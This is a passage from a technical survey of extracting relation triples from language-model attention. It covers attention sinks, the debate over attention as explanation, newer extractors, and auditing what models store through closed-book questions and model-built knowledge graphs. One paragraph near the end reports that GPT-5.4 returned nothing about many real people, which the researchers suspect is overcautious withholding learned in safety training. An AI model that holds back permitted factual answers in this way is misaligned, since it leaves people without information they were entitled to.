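Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages and measured the lengths of the vectors that the attention weights multiply. In an average attention head, the standard deviation of the lengths was 22% of the mean, so for most words the weight alone is a fair guide to the word's contribution. The exceptions are mainly punctuation and the markers that BERT adds to its input. For the separator, the marker that BERT puts after each text, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so large weights tended to go with short vectors. The correlation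 was −0.25 for periods and commas and −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

They also ran a test that resembles MAMA's search. They trained a transformer to translate German into English, then matched each English word to the German word with either the largest weight or the largest contribution. Using contributions instead of weights lowered the error rate from 29.8% to 25.0% in the best layer, and from 68.5% to 60.4% on average across all layers. The choice of layer made a much bigger difference than the choice between weights and contributions.

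The same correction could make MAMA miss some relations. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT gives common words shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's rarity and its vector's length. Weighting by length would make MAMA's search less likely to pick commas, but also less likely to pick "in", "of" and "was", and the search has to pick "in" to find "born in".

Contributions also have a direction, which a mean of attention weights ignores. If two attention heads add opposite vectors for the same token, the token contributes nothing overall, even though both weights are large. Measuring a token's contribution therefore requires adding its vectors from all the heads in a layer before taking the length of the sum.

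### Attention sinks

The separator's large weights and short vectors make it an attention sink. Clark and colleagues found that it received more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 of BERT-base. It appeared twice in each passage, and most passages were 128 tokens long, so evenly spread attention would have given it about 1.6%. In the deepest layers, more attention went to periods and commas than to the separator.

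Clark and colleagues doubted the explanation that the separator collects a summary of the passage for other tokens to use, because the separators gave more than 90% of their own attention to themselves and each other. They suggested that an attention head attends to the separator when the head's function does not apply. In the head that links objects to their verbs, for example, words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator. From layer 5 onwards, small changes in the attention to the separator also had very little effect on BERT's predictions. The short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found explain how so much attention can have so little effect.

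In later models, the main sink is usually the first token. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, measured the share of attention heads that gave this token an average weight above 0.8. The share was 46% in the 8B version of Llama 3.1, 73% in the 70B version and 78% in the 405B version.

In the smallest GPT-2 model, the attention weight on the first token hardly depends on which word it is. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) reports an average weight of 0.563 on that token in layers 4 to 11. Erasing the information about which word it was left the average at 0.561, but replacing the vector that marks the first position with the one for the second position lowered it to 0.017.

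Sinks arise at least partly because softmax makes every row of the attention matrix sum to 1, so when no token is relevant, an attention head still has to put its weight somewhere harmless. Barbero and colleagues show this in an attention head of Google's Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head attends to the marker at the start of the text, which has the shortest value vector.

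Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that some tasks require an attention sink. In the task studied, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero at every other token. A single softmax attention layer can do this with almost no error only if it puts nearly all its weight on the first token whenever the current token isn't the trigger. A model can solve the task without a sink if it uses a different attention formula that doesn't force the weights to sum to 1. Because the task is artificial, the proof doesn't show that every sink in a real model serves to keep the output near zero.

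In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with gates, which let the model turn down an attention head's output depending on the current token. Using one gate per head cut the sink ratio, a measure of how many heads have a sink, from 46% to 6.4%, and the model predicted text just as well. This is good evidence that sinks normally act as gates, and that models can be built without most of them.

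Researchers disagree about what else the sinks are for. Barbero and colleagues argued that sinks keep tokens from mixing too much information, and found more of them in small models trained on longer texts. Sun and colleagues found no such increase between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, and the sink ratio fell to 13% or less when training skipped predictions near the start of each text. They concluded that sinks help attention heads concentrate on nearby words. These explanations could both be partly right, since in both the sink limits what an attention head takes in from the rest of the text.

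According to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), sinks move around in models that write text by filling in hidden words over many steps. For those models, measuring where the sinks are would be safer than assuming that the first token is one.

### What a sink does to MAMA's search

A sink outside the two entities, such as BERT's separator, can't become part of the relation, but it lowers the scores. Suppose sinks take a share $s$ of each word's attention, and each link on the search path gets a share $r$ of what is left. MAMA then reads a weight of $(1-s)\,r$ for every link, and the average along the path is the same. To pass the cut-off of 0.005, the links need

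$$r > \frac{0.005}{1-s}$$

| Share taken by sinks | Share of the remaining attention that each link needs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 5% |
| 98% | 25% |
| 99.5% | 100% |

The cut-off is the same for every sentence and every model, so MAMA can reject a triple just because the sinks took more attention.

The problem may be smaller in the last layer, which MAMA reads. Ran-Milo and colleagues left that layer out of their GPT-2 measurements because sinks are known to be weaker there. A sink outside the entities doesn't change which candidate word gets the most attention at a given step, since it lowers the weights of all the candidate words in that row together.

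Attention sinks between the entities can change the extracted relation. From "Penner is survived by his brother, John", Wang and colleagues extracted the relation "his brother ,", including the comma. From a sentence that begins "Gadahn, also known as Azzam the American", they extracted ", also known as". The search could have skipped the comma in both sentences. A likely reason it didn't is that BERT's deep attention heads tend to give punctuation high weight, but confirming this would require the attention matrices for these sentences.

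In GPT-2, the sink can be the head entity. If the input is "Dylan was born in Minnesota" with no marker in front, "Dylan" is the first token. Because the weights from earlier words to later ones are zero, the search has to use the later word as the query. Every possible first step therefore uses a weight that goes to "Dylan". If that weight is 0.56, the average in the middle layers of the smallest model, a three-link path scores at least 0.56/3 = 0.19, even if the other two weights are zero. That is 37 times the cut-off. Triples whose head entity opens the sentence would pass the cut-off almost automatically, unless the sink is much weaker in the last layer.

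### Whether attention explains the output

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain why a model gives its answer. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that they do not. They tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word, on tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. Each network had one attention layer that weighed the words before the network answered.

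Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the answer changed when they left the word out. They then kept the rest of the network fixed and changed the attention weights directly. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the answer, and for many texts they could construct very different weights that gave almost the same answer. They argued that weights that can be replaced so easily shouldn't count as the reason for the answer.

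Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a network computes its attention weights from the same parameters as the rest of its processing, so weights constructed separately for each text may be ones no trained network would produce. They also pointed out that an answer can have more than one valid explanation.

In their own experiments, networks with equal attention weights did about as well as the originals on some of the tasks, so those tasks were a poor test of attention. They also trained entire networks to give similar answers with different attention weights. Finally, they gave the weights to a simpler model that saw each word without its context. The original weights helped this model more than the alternatives did, which suggests that they contained information about which words mattered.

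To extract triples, MAMA only requires that the attention weights correlate with the relations in the sentence, which is a weaker condition than the one either side was arguing about. An attention weight could point to the right verb even if changing it had no effect on the output, just as a barometer can predict rain even though moving its needle by hand doesn't change the weather.

Jain and Wallace's results are therefore compatible with claim (a), that attention weights help to find relations stated in a sentence, but they count against inferring from a correct triple that the model used that relation. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply doesn't support claim (b), that the triples are stored knowledge. Even if attention weights fully explained an answer, they would show which words the model had used, and those words could all have come from the input.

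Both papers also studied networks with a single attention layer right before the output. In a transformer, the attention weights in one layer are a much smaller part of the calculation.

### Mixing across layers

By the last layer, the vector at each position holds information from several words. For example, the vector at the position of "was" may contain a lot of information about "born". A large weight from "Dylan" to that position therefore links two positions, but not necessarily the words "Dylan" and "was".

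A simplified example shows how this can mislead the search. Suppose that after an early layer, the position of "was" holds 30% information from "was" and 70% from "born", while the position of "born" still holds only "born". In a later layer, "Dylan" attends to the position of "was" with weight 0.6 and to the position of "born" with weight 0.2. MAMA would choose "was", although "was" itself contributes only 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and "born" contributes 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.62.

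Barbero and colleagues derived a limit on how much a small change to one token can affect another token's vector after $L$ layers:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar{\alpha}^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots\, \bar{\alpha}^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

Each path goes from token $i$ to token $j$ through one position per layer. The formula multiplies the attention weights along each path and sums the products over all paths. $\bar{\alpha}$ combines the attention heads in a layer and includes what a token keeps of its own vector, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the model.

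The number of paths between two positions grows exponentially with the number of layers. "Dylan was born in Minnesota" has seven tokens, counting BERT's two markers, if no word is split. BERT-base has eleven layers before the last one, so there are $7^{10}$, or about 280 million, paths through those layers between any two positions. Most contribute almost nothing, but MAMA uses only the last layer's attention weights and ignores all of these paths.

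To observe mixing directly, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through Gemma 7B. The change also affected the vectors of other tokens, and removing the marker that served as the sink made this effect much larger. Sinks therefore limit mixing but don't prevent it.

Attention weights are still useful after mixing, since each layer adds to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it. The attention heads that match grammar well are also mostly in the middle of BERT, after several layers of mixing. But a weight in the last layer is weaker evidence about two particular words than the same weight in the first layer. Weighting by the value vectors doesn't solve this, because those vectors also contain mixed information.

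### Three checks on a link

The sinks should be removed from the matrix that the search reads but kept in the input. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with a fixed marker at the start of the input. Leaving out the marker raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, from 2.69 to 7.56. A model disrupted this much would give very different attention weights.

It also matters when the sinks are removed. Suppose one attention head is active in a sentence and another has nothing to do (the numbers are invented):

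| Attention head | Sink | was | born |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Idle | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Mean | 0.575 | 0.12 | 0.305 |

If we average the heads first, then remove the sink and rescale the remaining weights, "born" gets 0.72 and "was" gets 0.28. If we remove the sink from each head before averaging, the idle head gives 0.80 to "was", and the averages become 0.525 for "was" and 0.475 for "born", so the search would choose the wrong word. It is better to average first because the sink here keeps the idle head from having much influence.

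The next step is to multiply each value vector by its attention weight, add the results across all the attention heads, and use the length of the sum in place of the attention weight. The cut-off of 0.005 no longer applies, since these lengths aren't on the same scale as attention weights. Researchers would have to choose a new cut-off using labelled sentences, and could check at the same time whether the method loses too many prepositions.

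**Blocking the link and measuring the change** is the only one of the three checks that tests whether the model uses the link. Researchers used the same kind of knockout to trace stored facts. When the link is blocked, the softmax redistributes its weight to the other tokens. If the link had a weight of 0.4, all the other weights in the row grow by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, which can change the output by itself. Subtracting only the link's contribution avoids this.

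MAMA reads links from BERT's last layer, which limits the test further. No attention step follows that layer, so a link there from "Dylan" to "born" can affect only the model's prediction at the position of "Dylan", and blocking it can't change how BERT would fill a gap in place of "Minnesota". To test whether BERT uses "born" to fill that gap, researchers would have to hide "Minnesota", block the attention from the gap to "born" in every layer, and measure how far the probability of "Minnesota" falls. They should compare that drop with the drop from blocking an equally strong link to another word.

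A large drop would show that the model uses the word "born" for this prediction. A small drop would be harder to interpret, because the same information may reach the gap through other words. Someone who only wants correct triples can skip this test and measure accuracy on labelled sentences instead.

### Recognising relations from contributions

In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) used the contributions of attention heads to recognise relations in newer models, namely three Llama 3 models and one Qwen3 model with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each head, they calculated the total vector it adds at a given token, which is Kobayashi and colleagues' sum $y_i$ without the constant $b^V$. They kept the vector's components as well as its length, so they also had information about its direction.

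The researchers gave each model a sentence with two names blanked out and asked it to write the completed text. One sentence described a woman as the wife of the actor Jackie Shroff and the mother of Tiger Shroff. They read the contributions just before the model wrote the second name, when it had already seen all the words that state the relation.

They then trained a simple classifier on five examples of each of five relations, while the language model stayed frozen. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table shows accuracy on new sentences, with the range over the four models:

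| What the classifier used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Contributions of separate attention heads | 89.7–91.1% |
| Full attention state, not separated by attention head | 75.1–86.8% |
| Contributions from the first entity's last token only | 64.6–65.3% |

Keeping the attention heads separate helped, which fits the earlier evidence against averaging them. The last row shows that much of the useful information comes from outside the first entity's final position. MAMA's first step uses only links from the head entity, so it can miss this information. The comparison doesn't include plain attention weights, so we can't tell how much the value vectors added.

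With 16 relations to choose from, F1 fell to between 66.8 and 72.1. It also varied a lot by relation: in the largest Llama model, F1 was 99.2 for the constellation a star belongs to, but only 39.8 for "part of", which covers many more kinds of things. Specialised systems exceed 97% accuracy on a harder version of the five-relation task, so the contributions are informative but not the best way to classify relations.

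A classifier like this could just be picking up typical words, such as "bridge" for the relation "crosses". To check, Popovič and Färber ranked words by their influence on each decision and compared this ranking with one of the words typical of that relation in the examples. The correlation was weak, at about 0.1. Between 5.3% and 7.7% of the wrong answers met their criteria for strong reliance on typical words.

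They concluded that such words contribute to decisions but don't determine most of them. The evidence is less clear than those percentages suggest, because the percentages cover only wrong answers, and a classifier can also get the right answer from a typical word. About half of the evidence for the chosen relations came from typical words. Relations whose example sentences were more alike were also easier to recognise. Training the same classifier on the words alone would be a more direct control.

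The task was also easier than MAMA's. Every sentence expressed one of the listed relations, so the classifier never had to identify unrelated entities, and it returned a label rather than a phrase from the sentence. Tracing the label back to words in the sentence could help find such a phrase. In one example, it highlighted "crosses the river". In the examples that Popovič and Färber inspected by hand, this tracing picked out the words that state the relation more often than the average attention weights did.

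## Choosing between extracting from text and questioning the model

Better tools than MAMA now exist both for turning text into triples and for finding out what a language model has stored. A test of stored knowledge has to leave out the sentence that an extractor takes as input.

Researchers already treat extracting facts from a text and questioning a model as separate tasks. *A systematic review of relation extraction task since the emergence of Transformers* (Ringwald, Gandon and colleagues, 2025) defines relation extraction as finding the relations that a text expresses. It lists probing, which tests what a model knows, as a different task that often comes without a text. The two are still easy to confuse. The review's example of probing asks what country Paris is in and supplies the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", so a model could copy the answer.

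### Turning text into triples

The attention search scored 22.7 at best on CaRB, and newer methods have been scored on the same sentences. In *LLM-based Atomic Propositions Help Weak Extractors*, Pommeret, Gerald and colleagues (2026) gave two small Qwen3 models a short instruction to write down every factual triple in a sentence. In *DiffIE*, Fedorov and Malykh (2026) trained a new extractor and collected published scores for others.

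| Method | CaRB F1 | Training on labelled triples |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 12.4 | No |
| Attention search, GPT-2 XL | 22.7 | No |
| Prompted Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 38.7 | No |
| ClausIE (grammar rules) | 45.0 | No |
| DiffIE | 52.2 | 2,500 sentences |
| Prompted ChatGPT, reasoning step by step | 53.4 | No |
| DualOIE | 56.3 | Yes |

The scores come from different papers but seem roughly comparable. Stanford's extractor scored 20.4 in the test by Pommeret and colleagues and 23.0 in the one by Wang and colleagues.

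The larger Qwen3 model beats the attention search by 16 points without any labelled examples, but the smaller one does worse than the search. Both models are weak by late-2026 standards, and a current one would probably do better, although its CaRB score may not reflect that. The leading systems have scored between about 52 and 56 on CaRB since 2020, perhaps because systems and annotators disagree about where a phrase begins and ends.

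Stricter scoring changes the ranking. On BenchIE, which gives credit only for whole facts, DiffIE scored 34.3 and ClausIE, from 2013, scored 34.0, while the trained extractor IMoJIE scored 18.6. ClausIE also did well in *KGCQual* (2026), which combines errors in nouns and verbs into one measure. Its error on the WebNLG data set was 0.22, compared with 0.30 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.33 for Claude 3.7, though a small GPT-4 model did slightly better than ClausIE on another data set.

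DiffIE tags each word in a sentence as part of the head entity, the relation, the tail entity or none of them. It starts from random labels and corrects them in 16 steps, using a BERT model that Fedorov and Malykh trained further for this task. Different random starts can lead to different triples, so the program normally makes 512 attempts per sentence, groups the near-identical results and returns the four most frequent.

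DiffIE probably needs only a few hundred labelled sentences to outscore the attention search. On CaRB's development sentences, which Fedorov and Malykh also used to choose DiffIE's settings, it scored 14.4 after training on 50 sentences, 39.0 after 250 and 52.6 after 1,250. A GPT model wrote the labels, so they are cheap.

Computing time can matter more than a few points of F1. Fedorov and Malykh timed three systems on a single GPU, and their speeds imply the following times for a million sentences:

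| System | F1 (development sentences) | Sentences per second | Time for a million sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 49.5 | 0.28 | 41 days |
| DiffIE with 16 attempts per sentence | 49.3 | 14.2 | 20 hours |
| DetIE (trained tagger) | 45.1 | 686 | 24 minutes |

The attention search runs the model once per sentence and doesn't generate text, so it should be relatively fast. But unlike prompting, it doesn't work with closed models.

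### Triples that the text does not support

A prompted model can express a fact in words that the text doesn't contain. From a sentence that calls Marie Curie "a Polish-born physicist", Pommeret and colleagues give (Marie Curie, birthplace, Poland) as the desired output. The attention search could never return this triple, because neither "birthplace" nor "Poland" is in the sentence. But a prompted model could also write (Marie Curie, birthplace, Warsaw), which is true but would come from the model's memory rather than the sentence.

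About 40% of the triples GPT wrote for DiffIE's training data contained a phrase that did not match the sentence word for word, and Fedorov and Malykh discarded them. Many of these may have been correct paraphrases, so 40% is not the rate at which GPT invented facts. Neither Fedorov and Malykh nor Pommeret and colleagues measured how often a prompted model adds information that isn't in the sentence.

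Some benchmarks can reward a model for answering from memory instead of extracting from the text. *AutoOntic* (2026) points out that Text2KGBench takes single sentences from the middle of Wikipedia articles, but that its reference triples draw on the whole article. A sentence may not name the person it describes, so a model that recognises the passage could score well by filling in the name from memory.

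The same problem could affect Wiki-NRE, another benchmark built from Wikipedia. *Knowledge Restoration-driven Prompt Optimization* (2026) reports Wiki-NRE scores of about 50 for two prompting methods with GPT-4o-mini and 65 to 67 for runs with GPT-5. Better reading of the text probably explains much of the gap, but GPT-5 may also have memorized more of Wikipedia. The paper warns that extracting more triples can mean extracting unsupported ones.

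Prompted extraction can also fail because the program cannot read the model's output, as happened with a third of the outputs from one OpenAI model in *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026). In the same paper, Google's Gemma 4 went from an F1 of 0.039 with a minimal prompt to 0.702 in the full pipeline. The paper attributes the entire gain to prompt engineering, but the changes included softer matching of answers, which could raise the score by itself.

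A simple check is to look for each entity's words in the sentence. This catches "Warsaw" but also rejects "Poland", so it makes sense to have a person or a second model judge whether the sentence alone supports each rejected triple. *AutoOntic* used GPT-5.1 this way to check a benchmark's reference triples.

The attention search has one remaining advantage over prompting: it takes every word from the sentence, so its output doesn't need a check for invented words. DiffIE also uses only words from the sentence, and it scores more than twice as high on CaRB. A triple can still be wrong when all its words come from the sentence, as (Rolling Stone, wrote, pop song) was.

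Splitting long sentences into short ones first might help the attention search. Pommeret and colleagues trained a small model to do this, and it raised the recall of Stanford's extractor from 24.3% to 31.3% but lowered the F1 of the larger Qwen3 model from 38.7 to 33.2. The splitter also rewrites the text, so the triples could contain words that aren't in the original sentence.

### Asking the model without a sentence

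The obvious way to find out whether a model has stored a particular fact is to ask it a closed-book question. The wording affects the answer, so it is better to ask in several ways and count how often the model gives the same answer.

*Prompting as Probing* (Alivanistos, Báez Santamaría and colleagues, 2022) found that prompts to GPT-3 should allow it to give no answer, and that asking it whether each answer is true or false helps to remove wrong ones. The true-or-false question needs care in an audit, because it contains the fact being checked.

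Closed-book questions only cover what someone thought to ask, so researchers have built whole knowledge graphs by questioning models repeatedly. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version from 2023, in which Cohen and colleagues asked a model which relations apply to an entity and then asked for the tail entities of each relation, using several phrasings. This produced about 70 triples per starting entity. BertNet, also from 2023, queried models for lists instead.

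GPTKB used this process on a much larger scale. It starts with one entity, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and prompts the model for all the triples it can give about him. The model then marks which tail entities are names, each new name becomes the subject of another request, and the cycle repeats. None of the requests includes a source text.

| Graph | Model questioned | Triples | Entities | Cost |
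|---|---|---|---|---|
| First GPTKB | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | $3,500 |
| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | $14,000 |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | $7,000 |

*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents the second graph, and *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) presents the third. The third is smaller partly because it merges different names for the same thing. It also separates things that share a name. When the model lists "Munich" as a notable work of an actor, the program gives it similar existing entries with their descriptions, and the model identifies "Munich" as a film rather than the city. With names alone, the graph listed 365 members of the Eurozone. GPTKB 2.0 lists 30, and the actual number is 21.

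### How accurate and repeatable the answers are

Ghosh and colleagues had a language model check a sample of triples from GPTKB v1.5 against web search results, and it judged 75% of them true. For GPTKB 2.0, Hu and colleagues report 94.5% in a human check of 200 triples. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the models, judges and samples all differ. In an earlier trial by Hu and colleagues, raters who did not see a description of the subject judged only 83.5% of GPT-5.1's triples correct.

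How to treat claims that nobody can check also matters. For *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. In a random sample of claims, 68.4% were true, about 1% were clearly false, and the evidence could not settle the other 30.5%. These unsettled claims could be obscure facts or plausible inventions.

A false triple can still be a correct finding in an audit. If a model consistently outputs that the Transamerica Pyramid has wings near its base, as GPT-6-Luna did in one of these graphs, users will get that answer too, even though the wings are near the top. An answer that the model gives only once is a more serious problem for an audit.

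Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, built a small graph about ancient Babylon ten times with the same model and settings. Each run produced about 1,670 entities, but on average two runs shared only a third of their combined entities, which means about half of each run's entities also appeared in the other. The overlap was higher for well-known entities. They recommend keeping only what appears in several runs, and for their final graphs they kept triples that appeared in at least three of the ten.

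The results changed little with the starting entity but a lot with the language. The Turkish run found 412 entities, while the Italian run had found 11,759 when it was stopped after 96 hours. Some models never finished. After 96 hours, Llama 4 Scout had produced 440,000 entities about Babylon, many of them invented or off topic. The experiments did not include different wordings of the prompt.

The graphs also miss facts that follow from others. If a model names B as A's spouse, it should also name A as B's, but only 16% of spouse triples in GPTKB v1.5 had their counterpart. When Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing counterparts, it gave the right name 9% of the time, no answer 13% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. So the crawl had not simply overlooked most of these facts. An auditor should ask about a relation in both directions, because a model may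 produce it in only one.

### Facts the model has but does not state

*GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) describes a program that lets anyone build such a graph for a chosen topic and model, and calls the graph a "lower bound" on what the model holds. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, give an idea of how much could be missing. They asked 20 models for all their knowledge of 500 random Wikipedia subjects and compared the answers with reference facts from Wikipedia and the web. No model produced more than 35% of them.

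The models could produce some, but not all, of the remaining facts. Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of the 500 subjects at low reasoning effort, and for only 15 at high effort. Its recall rose from 17% to 31%, while its precision fell from 85% to 77%. The parameters were presumably the same at both settings, so at low effort the model left out facts that it could produce.

The wording of the prompt also affects the results. Llama 4 Scout had an F1 of 0.11 with the GPTKB prompt and 0.20 with the two-step method of Cohen and colleagues, which asks for relations first. Asking for triples in a fixed vocabulary raised the precision of all three models in this test but brought out fewer facts.

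GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 real people, and at most 16 in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training taught the model to hold back. The same model produced supposed facts about 22 of 100 nonexistent subjects. DeepSeek V3.2 did so for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. So neither an empty list nor an answer proves whether a model has stored anything about someone.

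### Does the model link this person to a crime?

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model associates Mara Ellison, an invented name, with fraud. The auditor has a news report that contains the sentence "Ellison was charged with fraud".

Attention search on this sentence would probably return (Ellison, charged with, fraud). The auditor would learn what the newspaper wrote, but not what the model has stored.

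MAMA's search might not even describe a report reliably. If the report reads "Prosecutors charged Ellison with fraud", the only word between the two entities is "with", so the best available triple is (Ellison, with, fraud). If it reads "Ellison was not convicted of fraud", the search could skip "was not" and return (Ellison, convicted of, fraud). MAMA's contiguity filter would keep this triple because "convicted" and "of" are adjacent. A good extractor would avoid these mistakes, but its output would still only describe the report.

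Closed-book questions test what the auditor wants to know, which is what the model says about a person without a source text. The auditor should turn off web search and start a new conversation for each question, so that the answer can't come from a document or an earlier message. "Who is Mara Ellison?" doesn't suggest a crime, but the answer may not mention one. "Has Mara Ellison been convicted of a crime?" is more likely to get an answer, but also to prompt a guess. A question that starts from the crime, such as who faced charges in a particular fraud case, may reveal a link that the other questions miss.

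The auditor then needs to ask the same questions about other names, some invented and some belonging to real people who are about equally well known and have no link to fraud. With 100 answers for Ellison and 100 for the comparison names, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Answers linking Ellison to fraud | Answers linking comparison names to fraud | Likely explanation |
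|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | The model associates Ellison with fraud |
| 40 | 38 | The questions lead the model to guess |
| 0, mostly refusals | 0, mostly refusals | The test can't tell |

Even the first result could be about a different Mara Ellison. Adding her job and city to some of the questions would help separate the two, as long as the comparison names get the same details. If the model's parameters are public, the auditor can also compare the probability of "fraud" after each name, which is less affected by refusals.

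For GPT-4.1, the auditor could also search GPTKB v1.5, which has a "convictedOf" relation. Finding Ellison there would be a good reason to question the model further, but her absence would mean very little. For GPT-5.1, the web interface in *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) shows the chain of questions that led to each triple and how the program decided which person the triple was about.

The choice of method and control depends on the purpose:

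| Purpose | Method | Required control | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract triples from a large collection of text | Trained extractor | Labelled sentences from the same kind of text | Missed facts and wrong phrase boundaries |
| Extract triples without labelled examples | Prompted language model | Check that the sentence alone supports each triple | Facts added from memory |
| Test whether a model has stored one fact | Closed-book questions in several wordings | The same questions about comparison names | Guesses and refusals |
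| Survey what a model will state | Knowledge graph built by repeated questioning | Repeated runs and checks against outside sources | Missing facts and confused namesakes |
| Study how attention weights reflect a sentence | Attention search | Shuffled attention weights | Wrong or incomplete relation phrases |
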